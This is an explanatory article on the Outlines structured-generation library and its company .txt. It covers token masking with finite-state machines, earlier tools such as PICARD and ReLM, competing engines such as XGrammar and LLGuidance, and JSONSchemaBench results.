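# Outlines, Normal Computing and .txt: making language models follow a required format

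## How Outlines began at Normal Computing and became the company .txt

Outlines is an open-source Python library that restricts a language model as it writes, so that the output must fit a format the programmer has specified. Its developers first called the technique guided generation and now call it structured generation. Researchers also call it constrained decoding. Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf started the library in 2023 at Normal Computing, a New York start-up, then left with a colleague, Dan Gerlanc, to build a company around it. The company writes its name as .txt, or as dottxt where a leading full stop would cause problems.

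Programs exchange data in fixed formats, very often in JSON, which sets out data as named fields inside braces, as in `{"origin": "CDG", "destination": "JFK"}`. A language model usually gets the format right, but occasionally it adds a friendly sentence in front or drops a bracket. A person can still understand the output, but a program that needs every brace and quotation mark in place stops with an error. In *No more bad outputs with structured generation*, a 2024 conference talk, Louf gave the example of a program that extracts flight details from emails. Even when the developer words the request very carefully, the result is sometimes a JSON decoding error.

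How often this happens depends on the model and on who runs it. Louf cited an experiment by the company Predibase in which Mistral 7B v0.1, a small open model from 2023, produced valid JSON only 17% of the time on its own and 99.9% with structured generation. Newer models do much better but still fail. Using figures that the model marketplace OpenRouter published for 3 to 9 November 2026, .txt reports that the same open model breaks between 0.1% and 10% of its tool calls (requests for another program to act), depending on the provider. This comparison warrants some caution because .txt chose it and sells a remedy. Even at a 1% failure rate, a job of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent.

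The easiest remedy is to write a better prompt. Louf, Klett and Simpson (2023) pointed out in *Eliminating hallucinations (fast!) in Large Language Models with Finite State Machines*, a post on Normal Computing's site, that the model picks its words by a statistical process, so a better prompt improves the odds without ruling out bad outputs. AutoGPT, a popular agent project that year, had an issue label just for incorrect JSON. Another remedy is to let the model write freely and clean up the output afterwards, for instance by searching a chatty paragraph for the one IP address it contains. This works as long as the answer is there and the clean-up code can handle the text around it. The program can also try again, which takes another full run. With Mistral's 17% success rate, a developer would need about six attempts on average, and five attempts in a row would all fail roughly 39% of the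 time (again assuming independence).

In structured generation, before the model chooses its next piece of text, the software rules out every piece that would break the format, so the model cannot produce a malformed answer. A length limit can still cut an answer off halfway, but the text up to that point fits the format.

### Tokens, probabilities and formats

A language model writes in tokens, which are fragments of text ranging from one character to a whole word. It might write the number 1.2 as "1" followed by ".2". Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can write. The examples in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) use GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

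At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software around it picks one. After "The capital of France is", " Paris" may get most of the probability, " the" a little, and every other token a tiny amount. When the software picks at random according to these probabilities, an unlikely wrong token will come up sooner or later, so even a model trained on millions of JSON documents occasionally breaks the format. Structured generation sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero, and the software picks among the others using the model's probabilities.

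The programmer can define what is forbidden in several ways. JSON Schema is a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document may contain. Louf and his co-authors used a schema for Pink Floyd singles in which the title must be text and the year a whole number, while the album and chart positions are optional. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `19[0-9]{2}` describes 19 followed by any two digits, so it matches 1952 but not 2001.

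Regular expressions can't describe formats that nest to any depth. Those formats need a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that can refer to themselves. The rule "an expression is a number, or an expression in brackets" allows 7, (7), ((7)) and so on, whereas a regular expression can only match brackets up to a depth fixed in advance. Python and SQL need grammars. JSON in general does too, because objects can contain objects, but many schemas have a fixed depth and can be translated into a regular expression. Louf and colleagues wrote the regular expression for the Pink Floyd singles by hand, and it fills several lines.

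None of these formats ensures that an answer is true. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 in what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model produced rambling text about a birth in "about 1895" near Paris. When its answer had to be a four-digit year beginning with 19, it gave 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. The title of the Normal Computing post therefore overstates the method's benefits by promising to eliminate hallucinations. The text is more modest, and jokes about GPT-2's lack of knowledge of Pink Floyd even when its JSON was valid.

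### Normal Computing, then and now

*Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) reports that former engineers and scientists from Google Brain, Google X and Palantir founded Normal Computing in 2022. The company announced $8.5 million in seed funding in June 2023. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Artificial Intelligence Startup Normal Computing Secures $8.5M to Enhance Access to AI*, it planned to help large companies use generative AI in complicated, high-stakes work and to develop what it called Probabilistic AI. Faris Sbahi, the chief executive, argued that unpredictable errors were tolerable in early consumer products but a serious obstacle in a company's core operations. A library that made language models reliably follow a required format suited that business well.

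Outlines was one of several projects at Normal Computing. The company's posts from autumn 2023 include a review of ways to explain what language models do, a method for attaching external memory to them, and Branches, a tool for trying out reasoning and planning algorithms. That November, the company also reported an experiment in which coupled electrical oscillators inverted a matrix by settling into equilibrium with their surroundings.

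Hardware later became the main business. In *Normal Computing Corp*, Sbahi, Martinez and Tan (2025) described a plan to build AI that designs and checks chip logic from written specifications, and then to make unconventional chips. In March 2026 the company raised another $50 million in a round led by Samsung Catalyst, and Sbahi told Goldman that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies by revenue were using its design software. Normal Computing now sells that software as Normal EDA and offers reference systems built on its own processors, which use thermal noise as part of the computation. The company says it has raised more than $85 million in total.

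### GPT-4 and two statisticians

A press release from dottxt (2024) gives the usual account of how the method came about. Louf, Willard and Gerlanc were at Normal Computing and had trouble with GPT-4 when they tried to extract data systematically and save people a great deal of manual work, so they developed the method in response. The company's current home page gives a shorter version, in which two statisticians were annoyed that a language model could not reliably fill in a form.

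Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the Outlines repository to 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Frustration with GPT-4 is therefore very unlikely to have prompted the first code, unless the team had early access. It better explains why the library turned towards structured generation over the following months. The package's summary on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is "Probabilistic Generative Model Programming", which also suggests that the original aim was wider than producing valid JSON.

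The remedy also did little for GPT-4 itself, because ruling out tokens at every step requires access to the next-token probabilities inside the software that runs the model, and OpenAI runs GPT-4 on its own servers. In 2024 Louf told an audience that Outlines focused only on open models and kept a connection to OpenAI mostly to compare results.

Louf and Willard had both come to language models from Bayesian statistics, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Louf took a doctorate in theoretical physics in 2015 and worked at Hugging Face and Ampersand before Normal Computing, according to AI Engineer's *Rémi Louf*. Louf's earlier software includes BlackJAX, a library for sampling from probability distributions, and MCX, which compiles probabilistic programs to make them run faster. Willard was a core developer of PyMC, a widely used Bayesian library. *miniKanren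 as a Tool for Symbolic Computation in Python* (Willard, 2020) discusses software that rewrites mathematical expressions into better ones, mainly for Bayesian modelling. Both also worked on Aesara, which the Aesara Project presents as an aid for building specialised compilers, programs that translate and improve other programs before they run. The third founder, Gerlanc, was vice-president of engineering at Normal Computing and had earlier led a team at Ampersand.

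Their training shows in the 2023 paper. Willard and Louf treat the next token as a random variable and the restriction as a way of deriving a new distribution from the model's own. This works with any function that supplies the probabilities. Louf and colleagues demonstrated this playfully in their post by attaching Outlines to a "language model" made from the gzip file compressor and asking it about *Moby-Dick*. Willard and Louf also borrowed from compilers. They used finite-state machines and parsers, the standard tools for recognising whether text follows a syntax, and adopted the habit of doing heavy computation once, before the program runs.

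The press release goes further and credits the team with a solution that nobody else had been able to find, but the paper does not support this. Willard and Louf listed several earlier systems for the same task, and acknowledged that a method published by Kuchnik and colleagues in 2023 had much of the same information and the same advantages of scale. They claimed that their own version used simpler machinery, which the maintainers of existing regular-expression libraries could adopt, and that it extended to grammars.

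### The move to .txt

Willard and Louf dated the paper 14 July 2023 and gave Normal Computing as their affiliation. Louf was still publishing on the company's site on 4 August, and dottxt had completed its first funding round by December. The founders therefore most likely left Normal Computing between August and December 2023, though neither company appears to have given a date.

Neither company appears to have published the terms of the separation. The few public comments sound friendly. In 2024 Normal Computing added a note to the August post saying "Our good friends at .txt have continued the outlines mission". As of 2026, Normal Computing still lists Outlines among its own open-source work, alongside a library called Posteriors.

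The repository's history also supports this. Ecosyste.ms lists its successive names as normal-computing/outlines, outlines-dev/outlines and dottxt-ai/outlines, and does not mark it as a fork (a separate copy of a project). Someone with administrator's rights must therefore have transferred the original, so Normal Computing either agreed to the move or had left those rights with the founders. The record does not give dates for the two transfers. The press release of 17 October 2024 still links to outlines-dev, so the move to dottxt-ai probably came later, but this is weak evidence because GitHub redirects old addresses.

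Outlines carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the legal notices, and which includes a grant of patent rights from the contributors. The founders could therefore have continued working from a copy of the code from their time at Normal Computing, whoever held the copyright, although the licence would not have given them the project's name.

Elaia, a European venture capital firm, led .txt's $3.2 million pre-seed round, which closed in December 2023. EQT Ventures led the $8.7 million seed round, which closed in August 2024. The company announced both on 17 October 2024 as a combined $11.9 million. Hobeika's *Announcing Our Investment in dottxt* describes an $11.9 million round led by EQT, but that sum covers both rounds. Seedcamp took part in each, and the individual backers included Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer of Hugging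 Face. .txt's *txt's mission is to make LLMs speak the language of every application* lists as backers the Elaia and Seedcamp partners who commented on the 2024 announcement.

That page lists only two company leaders, Louf as chief executive and Willard as chief scientific officer. Gerlanc, who was chief technology officer at the time of the funding, now offers part-time technical leadership to other companies. Willard and Louf had already signed .txt's own funding announcement as "the co-founders" without Gerlanc, though the press release for the same funding named all three.

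The investors were paying for proprietary software as well as the open library. The 2024 press release already mentioned a "proprietary, optimized" counterpart to Outlines, and .txt has since built proprietary commercial engines and a hosted service. .txt justifies keeping these products separate from the library by saying that serving models in production takes more than an open-source library. Anyone, including competitors, can still use the 2023 algorithm and the library.

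## How Outlines limits the model to permitted tokens

Willard and Louf rule out tokens with a mask, a list with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for each forbidden one. Before each choice, the software multiplies the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary by that token's mask value. Each choice requires a new mask because the permitted tokens depend on everything written so far.

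The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their total. If pᵢ is the probability of token i and mᵢ is its entry in the mask, the new probability is mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼmⱼpⱼ. Suppose a model gives "A" 50%, "." 20%, "42" 15%, ".2" 10% and "1" 5%, and the format permits only "42" and "1". Those two total 20%, so dividing by 20% raises them to 75% and 25%. "42" is still three times as likely as "1", but repeating this step over many tokens can distort the odds between whole answers.

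A model first produces raw scores, called logits, and the software turns each logit z into a probability proportional to e^z. Willard and Louf call the numbers they mask logits, but multiplying by zero to rule out a token only works on probabilities. A logit of zero gives e⁰ = 1, so the token would still be available, and if its logit had been negative, it would become more likely. Software that works on logits therefore sets those of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.

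Applying a mask is easy, but working out which tokens to permit can be slow. The obvious method is to append each token in the vocabulary to the text so far and test whether the result could still be completed as a valid answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that means 50,257 tests for every token written, or about ten million for an answer of 200 tokens. If each test restarts from the beginning of the answer, the tests also take longer as the answer grows.

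### How earlier tools found the permitted tokens

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) avoided most of the tests by checking only the model's k most probable tokens. It was designed to get valid SQL database queries from T5, a Google language model. Its parser could stop at the end of an incomplete query and resume when the next token arrived, without rereading the text. On the development questions of Spider, a standard collection of database questions, PICARD reduced the share of queries that failed to run from 12% to 2%. If none of the k tokens is valid, PICARD can't continue that draft of the query, even though a less probable token might have worked. It reduces this risk by keeping several drafts at once.

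*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) considered the whole vocabulary but skipped tests whose result it could infer. If a bracket can't come next, neither can any longer token that begins with a bracket. It also saved intermediate results, and with GPT-3 the checking added 8% to generation time on average. Its rules could go beyond syntax, for example by requiring that a column name exist in the user's database. The method also worked with models on OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. The software requested a complete program, found the first violation, requested one replacement token from the valid ones, and continued from there. Over 90% of programs needed at most three corrections.

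*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presented LMQL, a query language for language models. LMQL scans the entire vocabulary to find the permitted tokens. It can do this while the model is still computing its probabilities, so the scan adds no delay if it finishes first. LMQL's masks never exclude a valid token, but they may allow an invalid one when a constraint is hard to check early. LMQL then has to go back and try another continuation.

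Microsoft's Guidance library repeated the most work. According to Willard and Louf, the version available in July 2023 went through the whole vocabulary at each step and matched from the start of the answer each time. *Jsonformer* avoids much of this work by writing the fixed parts of a JSON document itself, such as braces and field names, and calling the model only for the values. Willison (2023) praised this approach in *Jsonformer*, a blog entry of 8 May, two months before the date on Willard and Louf's paper.

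The closest predecessor of Outlines is ReLM, a tool for testing what models know and have memorised, described in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022). With ReLM, the researchers could have GPT-2 XL rank every possible date for George Washington's birth, and the right date came in the top ten but not first. ReLM turns a regular expression into a network of permitted moves from one character to the next, then adds a shortcut wherever a single token covers several characters. The word "The" becomes a network with four routes: "The", "Th" + "e", "T" + "he" and "T" + "h" + "e". After this preparation, the permitted tokens are the moves that lead out of the current position, so ReLM doesn't have to scan the vocabulary again.

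In *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*, .txt calls Outlines "the first open-source library that made it practical" to enforce structured outputs during generation. Outlines wasn't the first to enforce them, since PICARD did so in 2021 with public code and ReLM was an open-source package that worked out the permitted tokens in advance. The claim therefore depends on "practical". It is partly justified, because PICARD needed a parser for each language, the ReLM prototype concentrated on GPT-2 and on testing, and Jsonformer handled only JSON. Guidance and LMQL were more general, however, so .txt's case against them rests mostly on speed.

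### Turning a pattern into a lookup table

Outlines gets its speed from a finite-state machine, which has five parts: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and a character, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. To check a string, the software starts in q₀ and makes one transition per character. The string matches if every transition exists and the last one ends in an accepting state. The software doesn't need to reread earlier text because the current state contains all the information needed to continue.

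Willard and Louf's example is the pattern `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*`, which matches any number of digits, an optional decimal point, and any number of further digits. Their toy vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". The machine has four states, and the table below lists the tokens permitted in each state and the state each token leads to.

| State | What the text so far contains | Permitted tokens (next state) | Forbidden tokens |
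|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | "." (2), "42" (1), ".2" (3), "1" (1) | "A" |
| 1 | digits only | "." (2), "42" (1), ".2" (3), "1" (1) | "A" |
| 2 | a point with no digit after it | "42" (3), "1" (3) | "A", ".", ".2" |
| 3 | a point and at least one digit after it | "42" (3), "1" (3) | "A", ".", ".2" |

The software builds this table, the index, before the model writes anything. For each token, the paper's Algorithm 3 finds every state that has a move for the token's first character and follows the remaining characters from there. If it reaches a state with no move for the next character, it drops that starting state. For ".2", the states with a move for the decimal point are 0 and 1, and from either one the path goes to state 2 and then state 3. The token "42" can start in all four states, and "A" can't start in any. The algorithm has to try every state because a token may appear anywhere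 in an answer.

Algorithm 4 repeats this for the whole vocabulary and files each token under the states from which its walk succeeded. During generation the software looks up the current state, masks everything that isn't on its list, lets the model's probabilities decide among the rest, and moves to the next state. If the model begins with ".2", the machine is in state 3, where only "42" and "1" can follow. If it begins with "1", the machine is in state 1 and all four numerical tokens are still available. (The paper prints ".42" in that list, evidently a slip for "42".)

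Outlines permits the end-of-text token only in an accepting state. Here every state is accepting because every part of the pattern is optional, so the empty string and a lone decimal point both count as numbers. Outlines enforces the pattern as written, even if it is looser than the programmer intended.

A lookup of this kind takes roughly the same time however large the vocabulary is, so finding the permitted tokens takes O(1) time on average instead of O(N), where N is the vocabulary size. The software still has to apply the mask to all N scores, but it does this in one quick array operation rather than matching each token separately.

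This method requires building the table and keeping it in memory. Willard and Louf called the building time "effectively irrelevant" because it comes before generation. That is reasonable if a program uses one format thousands of times, but less so if a server receives a new schema with every request. *SGLang* (2023), which describes an inference server (software that runs a model and answers many requests at once), reports that repeating the preparation for each request reduced throughput by a factor of 2.4.

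Willard and Louf also understate how much memory the method can need. They put the theoretical requirement at the number of states, but each state needs its own list of permitted tokens, so the upper limit is the number of states times the vocabulary size. A text field of up to 200 characters takes about 200 states, because the machine has to count characters, and most tokens are permitted in most of those states. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table could approach ten million entries. Willard and Louf believed that memory use would be relatively low on average, because an ordinary pattern rules out some tokens and leaves some states without an entry.

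To test speed, Outlines' developers had GPT-2 suggest a Python variable name with Outlines and with Guidance, and varied the maximum number of tokens. Guidance's time rose with length, a result they called "striking", as one would expect from software that starts again from the beginning at every step. The evidence is thin, because they used one small model and one simple pattern, took a single measurement at each length, and acknowledged that a configuration mistake might explain part of the gap. They also timed only the generation call, after setting up the pattern, so the comparison most likely leaves out the time to build the index. The test is better evidence that Guidance's time grows with length than it is for any particular speed ratio.

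### Formats that nest

A finite-state machine stores only its current state, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. For grammars, Willard and Louf used a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack, a list where the software adds and removes entries only at the top. In JSON, it could add an entry for every opening brace or square bracket and remove one for every closing one. Whether a token is permitted then depends on the stack as well as the state. The token "]}", for example, fits only if the innermost open structure is an array and the one around it is an object.

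Another difficulty is that a token can cross the boundary between two grammar symbols. A parser for Python works with symbols such as the keyword `def`, a name, or an opening bracket, which the model's tokens don't necessarily match. Suppose the model has written "def f". An ordinary parser would treat "f" as the function's complete name. But the next token might be "oo(", which completes the name "foo" and opens the list of arguments. The tokens "d", "ef" and "pass" are also allowed, because they make the name longer. The token "):" isn't allowed, because there is no open bracket to close.

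The software also has to allow for several readings of unfinished text. For example, "de" could become the keyword `def` or a name such as "default", depending on the characters that follow. Willard and Louf therefore combined, for each parser state, the finite-state machines of all the symbols that could come next. They ran every token through these combined machines and recorded which stack contents would allow each one. The software can search the resulting tree-shaped index using the top entries of the current stack.

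For a slightly extended Python grammar, this index took up only about 50 MB, which is small compared with a language model, even with redundant states left in. In the table for decimal numbers, for example, states 0 and 1 have identical entries, as do states 2 and 3, so two states would be enough. The paper's speed tests cover only regular expressions, not grammars.

### From a schema to a machine

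Most programmers who use Outlines never write a machine or even a regular expression. Kurt, in *Coalescence*, a post on .txt's blog, followed a small example through the library. The programmer defines a story character with two fields: a name, which must be John or Paul, and an age, which must be 20 or 30. Outlines translates the definition into JSON Schema and then into this regular expression:

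`\{"name":("John"|"Paul"),"age":(20|30)\}`

In the regular expression, a required field becomes fixed text, and a list of allowed values becomes a set of alternatives separated by vertical bars. Outlines turns the expression into a finite-state machine that reads characters, then builds an index of which tokens the chosen model, here Mistral 7B, can produce at each state. At the start, the model can produce only `{` or `{"`. After `{"`, it can produce only "n", "na", "nam" or "name".

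The regular expression is stricter than the schema. JSON fields can appear in any order, so a document that gives the age before the name would satisfy the schema, but the expression rules it out. This does little harm here because the program receiving the document can read either order. In other cases, a regular expression can't capture the schema at all. A .txt case study published by JSON Schema (2025), the project behind the standard, sorts the standard's features by difficulty. Finite-state machines can handle types, lists of allowed values and simple text patterns, but unlimited nesting needs a stack. Checking that all items in an array differ requires a record of every earlier item, and conditional rules depend on values the model has already written. Kurt acknowledged that regular expressions can't represent every schema, but considered an approximation good enough in most cases.

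### Adding tokens without running the model

In the name-and-age example, only four answers are possible, and most of their text is the same. After `{"`, the next four characters must be "name", but the model can produce them in eight ways, from the single token "name" to four separate letters. (A word of n letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such splits if the vocabulary contains every piece.) Running the model to choose among these splits is mostly wasted computation. In .txt's remedy, called coalescence, the software picks one split and adds its tokens without running the model.

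Kurt's simple version always takes the longest token, so the whole answer consists of nine tokens: `{"`, `name`, `":"`, the name, `","`, `age`, `":`, the age and `}`. The model chooses only the name and the age, and the software can add the other seven. Nine tokens for two choices is a ratio of 4.5, slightly short of the "at least" fivefold gain that Kurt claimed. The ratio also overstates the time saved, because the model must still process the added tokens before its next choice, although it can process consecutive ones in a single pass.

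The example is also unusually favourable, because a schema with long free-text fields would leave far less to skip. On a JSON task, *SGLang* measured a 1.6-fold increase in throughput from a similar technique. In *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine*, LMSYS calls this technique jump-forward decoding and credits Outlines' open-source code as its basis. Jsonformer had already filled in fixed text in 2023, but only for JSON. A finite-state machine lets the software find the fixed stretches of any regular expression automatically.

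The choice among the eight spellings can still affect the answer. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so "name" as one token is a different input from "n", "a", "m", "e". Ordinary training text mostly contains the single token, so the model has had less training on the four separate letters. The probabilities of "John" and "Paul" a few tokens later can therefore differ, even though the text is identical. Kurt warned that they might differ completely, but gave no measurements.

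The longest token is usually the safest choice because it tends to match how the model's training data was split, but it isn't always what the model would have written. Kuchnik and colleagues found non-standard splits in about 3% of the texts GPT-2 produced without a prompt, and in 2% for the larger GPT-2 XL. LMSYS dealt with this by adding the fixed text as characters and then splitting the entire text into tokens again, which required about 4% more computation.

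Token boundaries can also cause problems without skipping. At the end of a JSON string, a model is often most likely to produce the closing quotation mark and the following comma as one token. If the programmer's pattern stops at the quotation mark, the mask blocks that token, and the model may continue the string indefinitely. LMSYS therefore recommends using one regular expression for the whole document rather than joining several shorter ones.

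## How Outlines spread, and why servers adopted other engines

Outlines spread largely by being built into other software. The widely used open-source inference server vLLM included it, as did Hugging Face's own server, Text Generation Inference. Programmers could then attach a JSON schema to a request and get structured generation without installing Outlines themselves. .txt's *Outlines*, the introduction on the project's code page, lists NVIDIA, Cohere, Hugging Face and vLLM as trusting the library, but doesn't describe how they use it.

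On 6 August 2024 OpenAI introduced a similar guarantee for its own models under the name Structured Outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) credits five open-source libraries as inspiration: Outlines, Jsonformer, Instructor, Guidance and Lark. OpenAI had trained its new GPT-4o model to follow complicated schemas, which got it to 93% on the company's own test, and masking raised this to 100%. OpenAI warned that the values inside a valid document could still be wrong.

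Two months later, .txt (2024) named OpenAI and Cohere as early users of its platform. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges Outlines as an inspiration but doesn't confirm that OpenAI used the platform, and it describes a different method from the one Outlines was best known for. OpenAI turned each schema into a context-free grammar rather than a finite-state machine, so that it could handle nesting of any depth. Each new schema also had to be prepared before use, which usually took up to 10 seconds, or up to a minute for a complex one. OpenAI then kept the result for later requests.

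### What the download figures count

.txt's October 2024 press release reported 2.5 million downloads of Outlines. That same week, Tech.eu's *dottxt raises $11.9M to enhance LLM interaction capabilities* (2024) reported more than 3 million, including 600,000 in the previous month, so the press release's figure was probably about a month old. The total had passed 65 million by May 2026, according to .txt's *Announcing api.dottxt.ai*, and 70 million by November, according to .txt's home page.

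These download counts are much larger than the number of people who use Outlines. Every fetch by a person or program counts, so a company whose automated tests reinstall everything after each code change can add thousands of downloads on its own. If another package, such as vLLM, installs Outlines, that also counts as a download, even if nobody on that machine ever asks for a particular format.

Growth also seems to have slowed. Outlines averaged over 3 million downloads a month between October 2024 and May 2026, but only about 1 million from then until November if both totals were close to the round numbers. Even a November total just short of 80 million would mean no more than 2.5 million a month. Downloads could have dropped because servers stopped installing Outlines automatically, even if no programmer gave it up, but the totals alone can't show whether this happened.

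### Why vLLM changed its default

vLLM made a rival engine, XGrammar, its default soon after its release in November 2024. Contributors from BentoML and Red Hat explained the decision on the vLLM blog. A server gains speed by processing many requests as a batch, writing one token for each of them at every step. When a request arrived with a new schema, vLLM had to build the finite-state machine for it, which was slow, and every other request in the batch had to wait. The mask calculations held up the batch in the same way. Outlines' mode for context-free grammars was much slower still and occasionally crashed the server.

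Part of the trouble was that vLLM had connected Outlines through a logit processor, a function that adjusts the model's scores just before the software picks a token. Such a function can only affect the next token, so vLLM could not use .txt's coalescence technique, which adds several fixed tokens at once. vLLM connected XGrammar the same way at first, so this limit remained, but switching to XGrammar still made generating each token up to five times faster when the server was busy.

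XGrammar couldn't yet handle regular expressions, or schemas with text patterns or number ranges. vLLM therefore kept Outlines as a fallback for requests that used features XGrammar was known not to support.

### How XGrammar and LLGuidance find the permitted tokens

XGrammar follows a grammar with a stack, but does most of the checking in advance. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) base *XGrammar* on the observation that the current position in the grammar usually determines whether a token fits, regardless of what is on the stack. Inside a JSON string, for example, ordinary letters are always allowed. XGrammar stores these results before generation starts. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current structure and continue into the surrounding one. A quotation mark followed by a square bracket is valid only if the string is inside an array. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000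 tokens and a grammar for JSON, there were 1,134 such tokens, and working out in advance what could legally come next reduced the number to 120. The main processor checks these while the graphics processor runs the model, so the checks add almost no delay.

Dong and colleagues tested both engines on the SGLang server with Llama 3.1 8B. Each token took an average of 44.2 milliseconds with Outlines and 6.8 with XGrammar. Looking up the permitted tokens can account for very little of that difference, because in a separate test on other hardware, Outlines needed about 0.125 milliseconds to produce a mask of those tokens and XGrammar 0.036. Willard and Louf's lookup was fast, as they had promised, and most of the extra time probably went into building the index while the server waited.

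Dong and colleagues also reported that, in nested formats, Outlines could misjudge a token that covered several grammar symbols, because it considered only the most recent one. Willard and Louf had described a way to handle such tokens in 2023, which suggests that the released code did less than their paper proposed.

LLGuidance, which Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, is a redesign of the core of Guidance, the library that had looked much slower than Outlines in 2023. According to Moskal, Nori and colleagues in *LLGuidance*, the engine works out each mask while the model is writing, instead of using a prepared index, and rules tokens in or out in groups. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the format requires a digit, the engine rejects "a" and skips "ab", "and" and "ant" along with it. Nearly every token is allowed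 in free text, so the engine uses a different shortcut there. If a string can still grow by 20 characters, every ordinary token of up to 10 characters will fit, and the engine permits them all at once. A mask takes about 50 microseconds on average, and preparing a schema takes about 2 milliseconds.

According to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had moved Structured Outputs to LLGuidance by May 2025. They also list vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp (a program for running models on ordinary computers) and Chromium among the software that uses LLGuidance. In *We read the JSON Schema spec so you don't have to*, a post on .txt's blog, Shepherd writes that XGrammar is the default in most inference servers. XGrammar is a competitor of .txt, so Shepherd had no reason to exaggerate its success. For use inside vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, .txt offers its own commercial engine.

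### Outlines on real schemas

Outlines' developers had meanwhile moved the code that builds the index out of the main Python library and into outlines-core, a separate package written in Rust, which runs much faster than Python. Other software can use this package without the rest of Outlines. But a large comparison published in January 2025 showed that building the index was still slow.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas that people had written for real software, including tool definitions, settings for the Kubernetes server-management system, and article formats from *The Washington Post*. It grouped the schemas from GitHub by size, calling those with 10 to 30 fields "easy", 30 to 100 "medium" and 100 to 500 "hard". It tested Outlines 0.1.8, released on 6 December 2024, which already ran on outlines-core. Several of the researchers, including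 Cooper, Moskal and Nori, also built LLGuidance, so Guidance's strong results call for some caution.

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, wrote one document for each schema. Each engine had 40 seconds to prepare the schema and another 40 to finish the document. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which the document was valid, with a column for the model without an engine. The second column gives the percentage of schemas that Outlines accepted without an error.

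| Schemas | Accepted by Outlines | Valid with Outlines | Valid with Guidance | Valid with llama.cpp | Valid with XGrammar | Valid with no engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions (GlaiveAI) | 99 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| GitHub, easy | 86 | 59 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 65 |
| GitHub, medium | 72 | 29 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 38 |
| Kubernetes | 98 | 57 | 91 | 76 | 7 | 56 |
| *Washington Post* | 97 | 22 | 86 | 94 | 64 | 40 |
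| GitHub, hard | 47 | 3 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 13 |
| JSON Schema Store | 38 | 9 | 30 | 38 | 33 | 21 |

Outlines did well on short tool definitions and badly on almost everything else. On the medium and hard GitHub schemas, the *Washington Post* formats and the JSON Schema Store, a public collection, the model did better with no engine at all. (The same may be true of the easy GitHub schemas, but Geng and colleagues also give a compliance rate that implies 71% valid documents there, not 59%.)

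The main cause was slow processing. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process limits on array length and lists of allowed values, and Geng and colleagues counted every timeout as a failure. Their time limit is realistic for a server that constantly receives unfamiliar schemas, but not for a program that reuses one schema.

Geng and colleagues measured speed with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only on schemas that all the engines could handle. For tool definitions, Outlines typically took 3.48 seconds to prepare a schema, compared with 0.05 seconds for llama.cpp and less than 0.01 for Guidance. Each token then took 30 milliseconds with Outlines or llama.cpp, 15 with the model alone and 6 with Guidance, which adds fixed text without running the model. For medium GitHub schemas, Outlines typically took 8.05 seconds to prepare each one and 47 milliseconds per token.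 XGrammar had to run on different software, so its times per token aren't comparable, but it typically prepared a tool definition schema in 0.12 seconds and a medium GitHub schema in 0.20.

### When an engine ignores part of a schema

When an engine can't enforce a rule, it can either stop with an error or ignore the rule. Geng and colleagues also ran the engines through the official JSON Schema test suite, whose 43 usable categories pair schemas with valid and invalid documents. Outlines failed to prepare at least one schema in 42 of the categories, but let an invalid document through in only 8. XGrammar failed to prepare at least one schema in 3 categories and let invalid documents through in 38. Guidance failed to prepare at least one schema in 25 categories and let an invalid document through in 1.

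Letting an invalid document through is a silent failure: the engine accepts a schema but ignores one of its constraints without an error. Shepherd illustrates this with a short schema:

`{"type": "string", "format": "date", "pattern": "^2026"}`

The value must be a date, and the pattern requires it to begin with 2026. According to Shepherd, XGrammar and many other engines enforce the date format but ignore the pattern, so they would accept 2019-03-01. A programmer may not notice this for months, because a model reading documents from 2026 will mostly write dates from 2026.

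Shepherd blames engines that translate a schema into a grammar piece by piece. A rule for dates and a rule for text beginning with 2026 are each easy to write, but the engine has to combine them into one rule that satisfies both. dotjson, .txt's newer commercial engine, compiles the schema through three intermediate forms, each closer to a context-free grammar. Along the way, it merges constraints and checks that some document could satisfy them all. If one part of a schema limits a whole number to between 3 and 6 and another limits it to between 0 and 4, dotjson permits only 3 and 4. In .txt's test, XGrammar also allowed 2 and 5.

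Shepherd's comparison covers 59 features of JSON Schema. It lists 43 as supported by dotjson, 1 as partly supported, 14 as unsupported (the engine reports an error) and 1 as unsound (the engine accepts the schema but doesn't apply it correctly). For XGrammar it lists 28 as supported, 19 as unsupported and 12 as unsound. But the detailed results, in .txt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026), dated 9 January, list 27 as supported by XGrammar, 1 as unsupported and 31 as unsound. XGrammar's unsound features therefore make up about a fifth of the total on one .txt page and more than half on the other.

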